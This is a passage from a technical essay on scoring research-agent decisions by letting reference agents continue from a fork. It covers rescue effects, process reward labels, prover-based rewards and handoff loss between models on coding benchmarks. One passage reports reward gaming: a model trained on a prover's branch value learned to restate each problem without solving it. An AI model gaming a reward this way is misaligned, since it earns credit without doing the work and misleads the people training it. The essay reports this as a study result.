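Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether to judge an act by what the agent would do next or by what it could do next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates the dispute with the case of Professor Procrastinate. Holly Goldman introduced the case in 1978, and a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous. A student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job. If she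 declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate job. If she agrees and doesn't write it, the student gets no job. The professor is able to write the review, but she would not write it if she agreed to.

*Actualists* hold that she should decline, because declining would lead to a better outcome than agreeing. *Possibilists* hold that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she could take. The two-decision case has the same structure, where choosing B corresponds to agreeing and the good follow-up corresponds to writing the review. Self-continuation gives the actualist's answer, as an expected value, and Q-learning's maximum gives the possibilist's.

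The best argument for actualism is that following the possibilist's advice can lead to the worst outcome. A friend who knew the professor would tell her to decline. The argument also seems to apply to purely selfish choices: someone who will be too frightened to board a plane shouldn't buy the ticket. Possibilists reply that these cases confuse two obligations. The professor ought to agree and write the review, but *given that she won't write it*, she ought to decline. They add that good advice can differ from true advice, as with a contrary child who always does the opposite of what he is told.

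Possibilism's main attraction is that it doesn't excuse people from demanding obligations because of their own faults. Under actualism, the professor doesn't have to agree, precisely because she is unreliable. The simplest version of actualism also gives her requirements she can't jointly meet. It requires her to decline, since declining is better than agreeing, and it requires her to agree and write the review, since agreeing and writing it is better than declining. Goldman and others devised more careful versions to avoid this.

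Whether the professor could write the review depends on what "could" means. She can in the sense that each step will be open to her when she comes to it, but she can't in the sense that nothing she intends today will make her do it next week. An agent with a 5% chance of picking the good follow-up is in the same position, whereas an agent that lacks the skill to write the code can't do the work in either sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a person may also fail to follow through because of ignorance or a lack of dexterity, but the dispute is mostly about defects of character. Possibilists count only what an agent can do, so possibilism gives no reason to credit the unskilled agent with the work.

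B's lower value is therefore correct as a forecast. If this agent has to finish the work tonight, with its present habits, it should choose A. But the low value doesn't show that B is a bad direction, and it isn't a reason to stop training the agent on what comes after B. The possibilists' distinction suggests recording two values for B, 10 if followed by the good follow-up and 0.5 if followed by whatever this agent would do.

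### Why the scores expire

The forecast holds only for the agent that produced it, and execution rates can change quickly. In June 2025, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* described automated systems as too unreliable for open-ended research and used human researchers to carry out the ideas in its experiments. By January 2026, Si and colleagues reported completion rates of about 90% for Claude models on their pre-training task. These findings aren't directly comparable, because changing an existing codebase is much easier than carrying out a whole research project. Still, if an idea was scored low in early 2025 because no agent could code it, that score may already be out of date.

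Keeping worth and execution rate separate makes the scores easier to update. An evaluator who stored only B's score of 0.5 has to repeat every rollout when a new model arrives. An evaluator who also stored the worth of each follow-up and how often the agent chose it only needs to run the new model to the second fork. If the new model picks the good follow-up 40% of the time and can still carry it out, B is worth 4.0. Old scores do the most damage as training data, because a new model that learns from them will avoid directions that it could complete but its predecessor couldn't.

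## When a stronger agent carries on

A reference agent lets an evaluator compare different agents, as TD-Gammon's rollouts did for backgammon players. In the earlier example, choosing to tune (A) earns 1.9 and choosing to build the new component (B) earns 7.0, whichever agent makes the choice. The evaluator can test the agents months apart, as long as the reference agent and its settings stay the same.

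When a strong reference agent carries on, the measured value of difficult work is also much closer to its full worth. B's branch value is 70% of its worth instead of 10%, and three attempts at B all fail only 3% of the time, compared with 73% for the original agent.

The reference agent takes over only after the choice, but it then makes further decisions, and a strong agent can use those to undo the choice.

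### How rescue hides a bad choice

Suppose the fork has a third direction, C, which looks reasonable but can't improve the model. The original agent keeps working on C until its day runs out. Nine times in ten, the stronger agent sees the problem early, abandons C and builds B instead. It loses so little time that B is still worth 7.0.

| Who carries on | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
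| The original agent | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The stronger agent | 1.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 |

When the stronger agent carries on, C is worth 0.9 × 7.0 = 6.3. An agent that picked C now scores more than three times as much as one that picked A, even though C is a dead end and A works.

This is *rescue*: the agent that carries on repairs or reverses the choice under test. If it does so with probability r, and the good and bad choices would otherwise be worth V_good and V_bad, the gap between them shrinks to

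(1 − r) · (V_good − V_bad)

Here that is 0.1 × 7.0 = 0.7. An agent that could recover from anything would have r = 1, and its scores would not separate good choices from bad ones. Smaller gaps also take more rollouts to measure. Bringing the standard error of the difference below half the gap takes two rollouts each of B and C without rescue, and about 360 of each with it.

The 6.3 is a correct forecast for a project that the stronger agent will take over. If that agent can drop a dead end within the hour, choosing C did little harm. But the score is a poor measure of the judgment of the agent that chose C, because that agent would have spent the whole day on it.

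In research, a fixed budget limits how well a stronger agent can recover from a bad decision, because turning back takes time. If the agent needs half the day to see that C is hopeless, and its execution rate on B falls to 0.4 in the remaining hours, C is worth 3.6 instead of 6.3. The final score also has to be fine-grained enough to reflect that loss. A maths answer is marked only right or wrong, so a solution that recovers from a mistake gets the same score as one without the mistake.

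### Errors placed too early and too late

The best measurements of rescue come from mathematical reasoning, because people can check where a solution first goes wrong. Researchers often train *process reward models*, which grade each step of a solution, on rollouts like those Zhao and colleagues used. A model called the *completer* finishes each solution, and a step usually counts as correct if at least one of the completer's attempts reaches the right answer.

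*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution with an obvious error in its sixth step. The completer corrects the error and gets the right answer, so the usual rule labels the step correct. The paper instead divides the completer's estimated success rate after a step by its success rate from the start of the problem, and accepts the step only if the ratio is above 0.5. A step that cuts the rate from 0.8 to 0.3 then counts as wrong, although some attempts still succeed. This method can catch an error that the completer corrects only some of the time, but it misses one after which the completer succeeds as often as it did from the start, because the ratio is then 1.

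In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often such labels are wrong. They used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters acted as completers and made eight attempts from each step. The first step from which all eight attempts failed counted as the error.

This procedure can place the error too early if the completer can't finish the problem even from a correct step, which is the markdown described in the previous section. It can also place the error too late if the completer repairs the real error and fails only after further mistakes have accumulated. Ding and colleagues compared both kinds of misplacement with what they call self-confidence, the share of 16 fresh attempts at the whole problem that the completer got right.

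Labels that placed the error too early were mostly on problems that the completer seldom solved. Labels that placed it too late were concentrated on problems the completer usually solved when it was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the more capable of the two models discussed in detail, but were spread more evenly when it was Llama-3.1-8B. Overall, the labels were wrong for 51.8% of solutions with the Qwen model and 56.2% with the Llama model. Both models did best on problems they could usually solve, so a capable completer is still better than one that seldom solves the problem.

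Ding and colleagues then cleaned the labels with a procedure that favours problems the completer usually solves and softens the labels just before an apparent error. This reduced the share of wrong labels to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. Qwen, the stronger completer, still had a larger share of wrong labels, perhaps because its late errors fall on the problems that the procedure keeps.

Accepting a step when just one of eight attempts succeeds exaggerates how reliably the completer repairs wrong steps. If it repairs a wrong step only 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Averaging the attempts would score the step about 0.2. A research evaluator who averages rollouts should therefore see less distortion than these error rates suggest.

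Ding and colleagues conclude that the completer's ability must match the difficulty of the problem. This is a problem for research because a single reference agent will meet forks of very different difficulty. It will succeed from nearly every branch at the easy forks and fail from nearly every branch at the hardest, so the branch values will be close together in both cases.

### Rewarding progress under another agent

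Setlur and colleagues proposed that the agent carrying on should be neither too weak nor too strong. In their work, a prover μ tries to finish solutions that a base model π has begun. They wanted to train the base model, and guide its search, by rewarding individual steps as well as final answers.

The base model's own advantages are no help with this. Standard training on final answers already uses them, so adding them as a separate reward leaves the direction of the update unchanged. If the base model is weak, they are also close to zero on most steps. Setlur and colleagues therefore score each step by

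Q^π(s,a) + α · A^μ(s,a)

Q^π is the base model's chance of success after the step. A^μ is the prover's progress, meaning how much the step changes the prover's success rate, and α sets how much that progress counts. A correct step in a solution that later fails now gets some credit, which it wouldn't get from training on the final answer alone. In the research example, a run that chose B and then failed on a coding error would still get credit for choosing B.

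They use the prover's advantage, A^μ, because when they tried its branch value, Q^μ, the model learned to begin every answer by restating the problem and then failed to solve it. A capable prover is likely to succeed whether it starts before or after the restatement, so Q^μ is high even though the step achieves nothing. A^μ is about zero because the restatement doesn't change the success rate.

The ranking can depend on the weight α. In the research example, suppose the stronger agent is the prover and would pick A and B equally often. The combined score is then 1.8 − 2.55α for A and 1.0 + 2.55α for B, so B ranks higher once α exceeds about 0.16.

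### Separation and agreement

A theorem in the same paper describes which provers help. It assumes exact values and a separate probability for every action in every state. For a small update with learning rate η and α = 1, it says that the base model's expected result improves by at least a constant times

η · E_s[ Var_{a∼π}( A^μ(s,a) ) + E_{a∼π}( A^μ(s,a) · A^π(s,a) ) ]

The variance measures *separation*, how widely the prover's scores differ across the actions that the base model takes. A prover that fails from everywhere has no separation, and neither does one that succeeds from everywhere. The product measures *agreement*. It is positive when the prover and the base model tend to do better after the same actions, and negative when they do better after opposite ones. (The last lines of the published proof put a minus sign before this term, which contradicts the paper's own explanation.)

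The formula gives too much weight to separation. If the original agent picks A and B equally often, its advantages are +0.4 and −0.4, and the stronger agent's are −2.55 and +2.55. Separation is 6.50 and agreement is −1.02, so the formula guarantees an improvement from this fork. But the update makes the original agent more likely to pick B, which lowers its expected result while it still fails at B nine times in ten.

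The cause is another sign error, partway through the proof, where a difference between two averages is the wrong way round. The identity that Kakade and Langford proved in 2002 gives the effect of a small update directly, averaged over the states the agent visits:

η · E_s[ Var_{a∼π}( A^π(s,a) ) + E_{a∼π}( A^μ(s,a) · A^π(s,a) ) ]

The variance is now computed from the agent's own advantages, which training on final results uses anyway, so the prover contributes only through agreement. At this fork, variance and agreement add up to 0.16 − 1.02 = −0.86, a loss. Separation still matters because agreement multiplies the prover's advantages by the agent's. A prover whose advantages are all near zero adds almost nothing, while one that spreads the actions widely in the right order adds a lot.

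This applies to a single small update, and a prover that disagrees with the agent may still help over many updates. In the previous section's two-decision example, the agent stopped improving at the decision after B because it hardly ever chose B. A bonus from a stronger prover would keep the agent choosing B, despite the lower reward, until it had learned what to do after B.

Setlur and colleagues recommend a prover that runs the base model K times and keeps the best attempt. When answers are either right or wrong, this prover never reverses the base model's ranking of two steps, so agreement between the two can't be negative. It also multiplies small success rates by nearly K, which spreads them out. If K is too large, every rate approaches 1 and the differences between steps disappear.

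### The experiments

They first tried different provers on a toy task. The base model had to write ten symbols containing a hidden run of five, and earned a reward only if the whole run appeared. The prover was a simple program whose strength setting controlled how strongly it favoured the next correct symbol. The base model began at about strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, it reached 100% accuracy in 350 training iterations. Training on the final reward alone was ineffective.

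Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. Weaker provers rarely completed the run, even when the base model had written part of it correctly. Stronger ones completed it almost equally often no matter how it began, so the advantages were near zero in both cases.

The main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition maths problems. In the search experiments, the base model wrote several candidate next steps and a separate scoring model kept the most promising partial solutions. The scoring model had been trained to predict the prover's success rates, using about 20 rollouts per step, so the search needed no prover rollouts. With the same amount of computation, this search was over 8% more accurate than writing complete solutions and choosing among them with a model trained on final answers.

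Of the provers made from the 2-billion-parameter base model's own attempts, best-of-4 was the best, beating best-of-2 and best-of-32 at every search size. Setlur and colleagues also used the three models as provers for one another, and later compared two of them as provers for reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Use | Provers compared | Best prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Search | 2B, 9B, 27B | 9B |
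| 9B | Search | 2B, 9B, 27B | 27B |
| 27B | Search | 2B, 9B, 27B | 9B |
| 2B | Training | 2B, 9B | 2B |
| 9B | Training | 2B, 9B | 2B |

With the 27-billion model, a weaker prover beat a stronger one, which surprised the researchers. The stronger prover was the base model itself, so the result is evidence against self-continuation, not against stronger agents. The 2-billion model provides better evidence against very strong provers. In search, it gained more from the 9-billion prover than from the 27-billion one, and in training, it gained more from its own starting version than from the 9-billion one. But the 9-billion model did best in search with the strongest prover available, so there is no simple rule about relative size.

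Training with the combined reward raised accuracy by 11% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 15% for the 9-billion-parameter model, over 7% more than training on final answers did. The provers stayed fixed and the models in training soon overtook them, but the provers remained useful. Setlur and colleagues expect that updating the prover during training would help more, but didn't test this.

### Later tests of the prover idea

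*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) compared the combined reward with ordinary rollout labels on newer models, using the steps of 80,000 solutions. The ordinary label for each step was Qwen3-8B-Base's success rate over eight attempts from that step. The combined label added the progress of a much smaller prover, with 1.5 billion parameters, measured over four attempts.

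The combined reward and ordinary labels discriminated about equally well, with AUCs of 0.757 and 0.759 (0.5 is chance). Grading models trained on the combined labels scored 49.6 on PRMBench, a test of step-by-step grading, against 38.8 for those trained on ordinary labels. When the grading models chose among candidate solutions to 500 maths problems, those trained on the combined labels scored 47.2% against 45.4%, a difference of nine problems. The combined reward required 2.38 times as many generated tokens as ordinary labels.

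These results support the prover idea but make the practical gain look smaller than in the original experiments. Lee and colleagues used only one prover, a weak one, so they didn't test whether a prover of medium strength works best. They were also proposing a rival method, which skips most or all of the rollouts and measures how much each step raises the model's probability of the right answer relative to wrong ones. It beat both kinds of rollout label using about 2% of the tokens, but it can't replace rollouts for a research decision because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

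Sun and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both found completers succeeding from wrong steps, which confirms the argument about provers that are too strong. None of these studies involves research decisions. In maths, a strong prover makes the scores nearly equal because every correct answer is worth the same, but research directions also differ in how much they are worth once completed. In the example, the stronger agent completes both A and B most of the time, and their scores still differ by 5.1.

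### Rolling out with a reference, the learner or a mixture

The choice between these continuation policies is older than language-model agents. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied it in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (2015) for tasks in which each decision affects later ones, such as labelling every word in a sentence with its part of speech. A program learns to make these decisions with help from a reference policy, which may be far from optimal.

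The *roll-in* is the part of a run that leads up to the decision, and the *roll-out* is the part that follows it. The learner should do the roll-in. If the reference policy does it, the learner encounters only the good states that the reference policy reaches and never learns to recover from its own mistakes. For research agents, this means taking forks from the agent's own runs, even if a stronger agent finishes the branches.

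Rolling out with the reference works well if the reference is optimal. If it isn't, the learner can end up with a policy that it could improve greatly by changing one decision. Suppose the reference earns 2 after A and 1.9 after B, because it makes a poor choice later in B, while the learner would earn 2 after A and 10 after B. Reference rollouts favour A, so the learner chooses A and earns 2, even though it could already earn 10 by choosing B. A reference agent that is stronger overall can still cause this loss wherever the learner is better.

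Rolling out with the learner, or self-continuation, avoids this loss but makes no use of the reference. This turns the task into ordinary reinforcement learning, which is much harder.

Chang and colleagues recommend a mixture. For each rollout, the reference finishes the whole branch with probability β, and otherwise the learner does. The expected score of an option is then

β · Q^ref(s,a) + (1 − β) · Q^π(s,a)

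At β = 0.5, the research example gives 1.85 for A and 4.0 for B, and B ranks higher whenever β exceeds about 0.14. The mixture bounds a weighted average of two shortfalls, one against the reference and one against the best single change to the learner's own decisions. The learner does nearly as well as the reference if the reference is good, and still ends up close to *locally optimal* if it is poor, meaning no change to one decision would improve the learner's result. It may still miss improvements that need two changes at once, as self-continuation does.

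The algorithm randomly picks the reference or the learner separately for each option. A single comparison can therefore compare A finished by the learner with B finished by the reference, the mismatch that produced a misleading 5.2 in the earlier arithmetic. The effect of this mismatch averages out over thousands of sentences, but with only a handful of research rollouts, an evaluator should pick one agent at random for each comparison and use it for every option.

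*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) applies these ideas to language models, with a second model as the guide. Relying on the guide's roll-outs first and switching to the model's own later worked better than mixing the two models' advantages in every update. The same order makes sense for a research agent, which can use a stronger agent's continuations to find directions worth learning and then its own to see what it can do with them.

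### Good moves for someone else

Chess players often take an engine's recommended move and then find that they can't follow it up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with teams made up of a strong engine and Maia, a program that imitates weak human players. In one variant, a coin flip decided which of the two played each move. Teams whose engine looked two moves ahead and allowed for Maia's likely replies took 66.5% of the points against teams whose engine was Leela, which is superhuman. Playing alone, the same engine took only 14% against Leela. In another variant, the strong partner named the type of piece and Maia chose the move. A program that added search to Maia's own judgment took about 60% against Leela's team, but under 1% when it and Leela each played alone. A grader that let Leela finish every game would have preferred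 the moves of the losing teams. In the same way, a strong reference agent can recommend B to an agent that will have to finish it alone and will probably fail.

### Training an agent and measuring its judgment

A prover can be good for training without being a good yardstick for evaluation. A developer can judge a prover by whether the agent improves, and can replace it when it stops helping. If the prover misjudges some steps, the Q^π term still bases part of the agent's reward on the results it actually gets. A yardstick has no such correction, so it has to rank the options correctly for the evaluator's question. It also has to be the same for every agent.

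The provers that did well in the experiments fail these requirements. Best-of-4 of the agent's own attempts is a different prover for each agent, so it can't rank agents against each other. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice for training the 9-billion-parameter model, but as a judge it would give a score near zero to any direction it couldn't complete. Conversely, a reference agent that recovers from every choice gives them all nearly equal scores, which teach the learner nothing but are correct if that agent will do the later work.

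A single strong reference can also favour the directions that suit it. Suppose another agent completes A 99% of the time and B 15% of the time. It is better than the original agent at both, but its rollouts give A a value of 1.98 and B a value of 1.5, the opposite order from the first stronger agent. An evaluator with only one of these references would report its order as a fact about the directions. Running two reference agents from different developers would reveal the disagreement.

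The same bias can affect a ranking of agents. An agent built on the same model as the reference will probably prefer directions that both are good at pursuing, and the reference's rollouts will then favor those choices. Tesauro and Galperin suspected this kind of bias with TD-Gammon.

A stronger agent also has to continue from files and notes it didn't produce, which can lower its results, possibly more on some branches than on others.

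### When no stronger agent exists

The most capable agent available has no stronger agent to carry on from its decisions. This may matter little for training, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did better in search with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself. It matters more for measuring judgment, because a weaker reference misjudges the best agent's boldest decisions most. If the reference completes B only 2% of the time, B is valued at 0.2, and a frontier agent that rightly chose B appears to have chosen badly.

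The same agent with more resources can substitute for a stronger agent. An agent with three days is usually a stronger continuation policy than the same agent with one day. The extra time reduces failures from slow debugging, but it doesn't supply knowledge that the model lacks, and the agent may repeat the same poor choices later in the branch. Human researchers, or several attempts by the same agent, can also serve as substitutes.

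An evaluator can also save the fork and score it later, when a stronger agent exists. The evaluator must then keep the whole state and run every agent's forks with that stronger agent so that the scores stay comparable. This is too slow for a decision that someone has to make today, but it suits a benchmark that tracks how well successive agents choose.

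## What is lost when one agent takes over another's branch

A reference agent that takes over at a fork gets the edited files and usually a full transcript, a summary or notes of the steps that produced them. It doesn't get anything the first agent worked out but never wrote down, such as the reason for an odd line of code or a half-finished plan for the next experiments.

Even a complete transcript doesn't mark which choices are settled and which tasks are still open, so the new agent has to work that out. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must pay an invoice and send the receipt. Another agent takes over after the payment has gone through but before the receipt is sent. The new agent must not pay again, switch to a different invoice, or report success before sending the receipt.

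*Handoff loss* is how much worse an agent's result is when it continues from another agent's work and context than when it continues from an equally advanced position it reached itself. Poor work by the first agent also lowers the final result, but that work is part of the state at the fork and would hold back any agent that continued from it. Most experiments measure the two effects together.

### Switching models in the middle of a coding task

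Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, ran the largest of these experiments, on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol, so that each pair had a cheaper, weaker model and a stronger one from the same family. One model began each task and the other finished it, and they tested both orders. They switched models at one of seven points, from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the first model's usual run length on tasks of similar difficulty.

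The second model always kept the edited files, along with the full transcript, a summary by the first model, a summary by the second model, or no record at all. Two handoff directions, seven switch points and four record options make 56 configurations. Running each model alone adds two more, for 58 per family and 58,000 runs in total.

The main measure is the share of the quality gap that a switched run recovers. On the tasks that reached the switch, Haiku alone solved 60.7% and Opus alone solved 79.2%. Opus solved 69.2% when it took over from Haiku with the full transcript, so it recovered a little under half of the gap. The table gives this share for every combination, averaged over the switch points.

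| What the second model got besides the files | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the second model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Nothing | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A stronger model did best without the transcript, while a weaker model did worst without it. Dropping the transcript raised the stronger model's pass rate by 3.1 percentage points for Claude and 12.2 for GPT, and lowered the weaker model's by 4.7 and 5.6 points. All four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The rules for passing on the files were the same in every condition, so these differences come from the transcript. A strong model's transcript seems to guide a weaker one, while a weak model's transcript leads a stronger one to repeat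 or build on the weak model's mistakes.

Dropping the transcript doesn't remove the whole shortfall. Opus's solve rate was still 6.8 points lower than when it worked alone, and Sol's was 4.0 points lower. Some of that must be damage from the weaker model's edits, but the experiment can't measure how much.

Agents recovered less of the gap when they took over later. With the full transcript, Opus recovered 57% after an early switch and 39% after a late one, while Sol recovered 44% and 30%. An evaluator who compares scores from early and late forks should therefore expect a stronger reference agent to do worse at the late ones, regardless of how good the decisions there were.

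In the full-transcript condition, the second model got no notice that a different model had written the earlier messages. Adding a short one raised Opus's pass rate from 69.3% to 70.5%, a small gain for very little effort.

Ganz and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the stronger model discarded the weaker model's work and restarted. For Claude, restarting was better on both cost and tasks solved. It cost $0.90 per task, including the discarded work, against $1.61 for continuing from the full transcript, and it solved as many tasks as Opus alone. For GPT, restarting solved 83.7% of tasks instead of 67.5%, but cost $0.51 per task instead of $0.36. They ran each configuration only once per task, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

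### Other takeovers

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, found a similar asymmetry with other models. In one experiment, Kimi K3 and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B took over from each other on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The new model got the history either in its context or as a searchable log file.

| Who did the work | History in context | History as a log file |
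|---|---|---|
| Qwen to 30%, then Kimi | 47.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen to 75%, then Kimi | 37.2% | 50.4% |
| Kimi to 30%, then Qwen | 69.9% | 56.6% |
| Kimi to 75%, then Qwen | 76.1% | 76.1% |

Working alone, Kimi solved 73.5% and Qwen solved 29.2%. Kimi did better when it could consult Qwen's history without having all of it in view, while Qwen did better with Kimi's history in view. When GPT-5.6 Sol handed over to Qwen, however, the log file worked better in three of four comparisons, perhaps because Sol's transcript is less useful without its full reasoning.

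One case in *AgentBaton* shows how much unwritten understanding can matter. The task was to fit peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of how a material scatters light. After 30% of its run, Sol had inspected the data but hadn't yet understood the horizontal axis. When Qwen took over at that point, it fitted the peaks in the wrong coordinates and failed. When it took over at 45% instead, Sol had already found and checked the coordinate conversion, and Qwen succeeded.

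The researchers trained a small model to recognise when a task is ready to hand over, usually once there is a substantial piece of work, some test feedback and a narrow problem left to fix. Across 11 pairs of models, switching at those moments cut costs by 65.9% on average, although this figure treats Qwen's computation as free. A takeover can also improve the result, and some did better than either model working alone. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 76.1% of DeepSWE after taking over from Claude Opus 5, compared with 67.3% for Opus alone and 60.2% for Luna alone.

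The loss also depends on who receives the work. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models the same unfinished work. Their benchmark has 300 tasks that test whether a model can find the relevant code in a real project, and 739 synthetic tasks that test whether it can continue correctly from what has already happened. All six models found code better with structured notes than with an equally long extract from the end of the transcript. On the synthetic tasks, the notes helped at least one model in 536 cases but all six in only 48.

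GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 44.7% of the synthetic tasks with the recent transcript, 52.1% with structured notes and 57.9% with the full history. Given the correct current state directly, it reached 85.3%. That figure is an upper limit because the supplied state gives away part of the answer, but it suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out the current state from a record that already contains the facts.

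### When notes replace the record

Long research runs often outgrow the amount of text a model can read at once, so a new agent may get only notes. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured what is lost this way in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives of a game and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The layout changed with every life but the rules stayed the same. Scores for each life ranged from 0 to 5.

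All six models scored lower in the chain, by 0.26 to 0.67 points over the last four lives. The limit of 300 characters wasn't the main problem, since notes of that length by the games' designer raised every model's score to at least 4.6. Two further conditions show where the loss came from. These are the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its loss was largest:

| What each new player got | Score |
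|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| (One player throughout) | 4.24 |

The total loss is 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59. Of this, 1.82 comes from writing each note from the previous one and 0.82 from shortening the record to 300 characters. Changing the player has almost no effect (−0.05). Choosing the games with the largest losses tends to exaggerate the 1.82, but across all 56 games, notes based on the full record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost. Asking for notes with evidence or a list of open questions made little difference.

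A full record did no harm here, while a full transcript held back the stronger models on SWE-bench. This may be because Liu's new players were copies of the same model, the record left out the earlier players' reasoning, and every life began with a fresh game. On SWE-bench, Opus inherited a weaker model's reasoning along with its edits.

### How handoff loss changes a score

Let V_A and V_B be what the reference agent would earn on each branch without any handoff loss, and let h_A and h_B be the losses. The measured values are V_A − h_A and V_B − h_B, so

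measured gap = (V_B − V_A) − (h_B − h_A)

If an agent loses the same amount on both branches by taking them over, the gap between them doesn't change. In the earlier example, the stronger agent gets 1.9 on A (tuning) and 7.0 on B (the new component). If it loses 0.5 on both, the gap is still 5.1. If it loses 0.1 on A and 3.0 on B, the gap shrinks to 2.2. If it loses over 5.1 more on B than on A, the ranking flips. Running more rollouts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

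The same drop in reliability takes more value from the option that is worth more when executed. Suppose the takeover lowers both execution rates by 0.2. A loses 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and B loses 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, so the gap falls to 3.5. If the takeover instead cuts both rates by a fifth, the gap falls to about 4.1. A proportional cut of any size preserves the ranking because the ratio of the two rates stays the same.

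Both branches start from the same files and the same record, but the losses differ because an agent needs different information to continue each one. To continue with A, it needs the training script and the list of settings already tried, and both are probably in the files. To continue with B, it may need the first agent's understanding of why the present component fails, which may not be written down anywhere.

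The results from Liu's games support this. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 points in games that a single player solved within two lives, 0.62 in those that took three or four, and 1.01 in those that took longer or that it never solved. The loss was also small for weaker models in games they could hardly learn, since they had little to pass on. A handover is therefore most likely to hurt a direction that the first agent has only just begun to understand.

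The transcript can also favour one branch. If the first agent spent an hour arguing for B before choosing it, the transcript contains a plan for B. When the evaluator forces A instead, the reference agent reads the same argument for B and then has to continue with A. Passing on the transcript could help B or hinder A, and dropping it would remove both effects.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for each reference agent wouldn't correct these biases. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found that replacing the model for only the last turn of a conversation could change the success rate on an instruction-following test by −8 to +13 percentage points. Two terms, one for the model that wrote the earlier turns and one for the model that took over, explained about 70% of the variation. A penalty per model can't capture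 the rest, even if the two branches need the same things.

When an evaluator compares agents at forks from their own runs, the quality of their earlier work also affects the scores. In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) let two versions of a model take over from each other in travel-planning and simulated household tasks. The first was trained on examples, and the second was trained further by reinforcement learning. Using the second version instead of the first for the later work helped more when the second had also done the earlier work. In the household tasks, this was mainly because the second version more often reached a position from which the task could still be finished. Giving every agent the same saved forks avoids this problem, but then the agents must decide in the middle of someone else's work, which may also affect their choices.

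### What may differ in research

These studies cover coding, web search, conversation and synthetic tasks, but none involves handing over a research project. An agent that takes over a coding task can often recover missing information by rerunning the tests. In research, the missing information may be the result of a six-hour training run. Dropping the transcript worked best for strong models on SWE-bench, but it could be a poor choice for research. A log file that the new agent can search may be a better compromise.

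Losses may also be largest just after an experiment has failed, which is when many research forks occur. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points in 75 coding tasks and let three models, including a fresh copy of Qwen, continue with or without a record of its work. Continuing from the files alone took the most effort after a failed test and a first attempt at a fix, when the files no longer showed what had failed or why the code had changed. At those points, the record raised the fresh copy's success rate by up to 12.9 percentage points, compared with at most 6.1 across all points.

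Evidence gathered from outside sources, however, seems to transfer well. Ganz and colleagues found that Sol recovered 95.8% of the quality gap when it took over from Luna with the full transcript on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require web searches. What a research agent has read may therefore transfer better than its code.

### Controls

The most direct control is to hand the agent's work to a fresh copy of the same agent. The evaluator stops the agent at the fork, gives the copy the same files and the same form of record that the reference agent will get, and compares the copy's results with those of uninterrupted runs. Suppose the original agent scores 1.8 on A and 1.0 on B without interruption, and the fresh copy scores 1.7 and 0.6. The copy keeps 94% of A's value but only 60% of B's, so this handoff method is biased against B.

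If the reference agent keeps the same proportions of value, its measured values will be about 1.8 and 4.2, and dividing by those proportions gives back 1.9 and 7.0. That assumption is doubtful, because a stronger agent may rediscover missing information more easily and may also be misled by a weaker agent's reasoning, which the fresh copy can't reveal. The test also needs many rollouts, since the original agent completes B only one time in ten.

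A less demanding precaution is to vary what the reference agent receives. If B beats A whether the agent gets the full transcript, a summary or only the files, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the handoff. Where notes are unavoidable, Liu's results suggest writing them from the whole record rather than from earlier notes.

The evaluator can also restart the reference agent from the original task and tell it which direction to take. The agent inherits nothing, so nothing is lost in a handoff, but it reaches the choice with different code and a different remaining budget. If B does much better after a restart than after a takeover, the handoff may have hurt the reference agent's performance, or the first agent's code may be a bad base for B. If the code is the problem, B's low score after the takeover is correct for this fork. The evaluator could help distinguish the two explanations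 by repairing the code, leaving the record unchanged, and repeating the takeover.

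## When the best of several attempts counts

If no stronger agent is available to carry on, the same agent can try a branch several times and keep the best result. Under best-of-n continuation, μ consists of n runs of the agent and a *selector*, the person or program that picks one of the n results. This can make the agent several times more likely to complete a difficult direction, even though it is no better at any single step.

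### How extra attempts change the ranking

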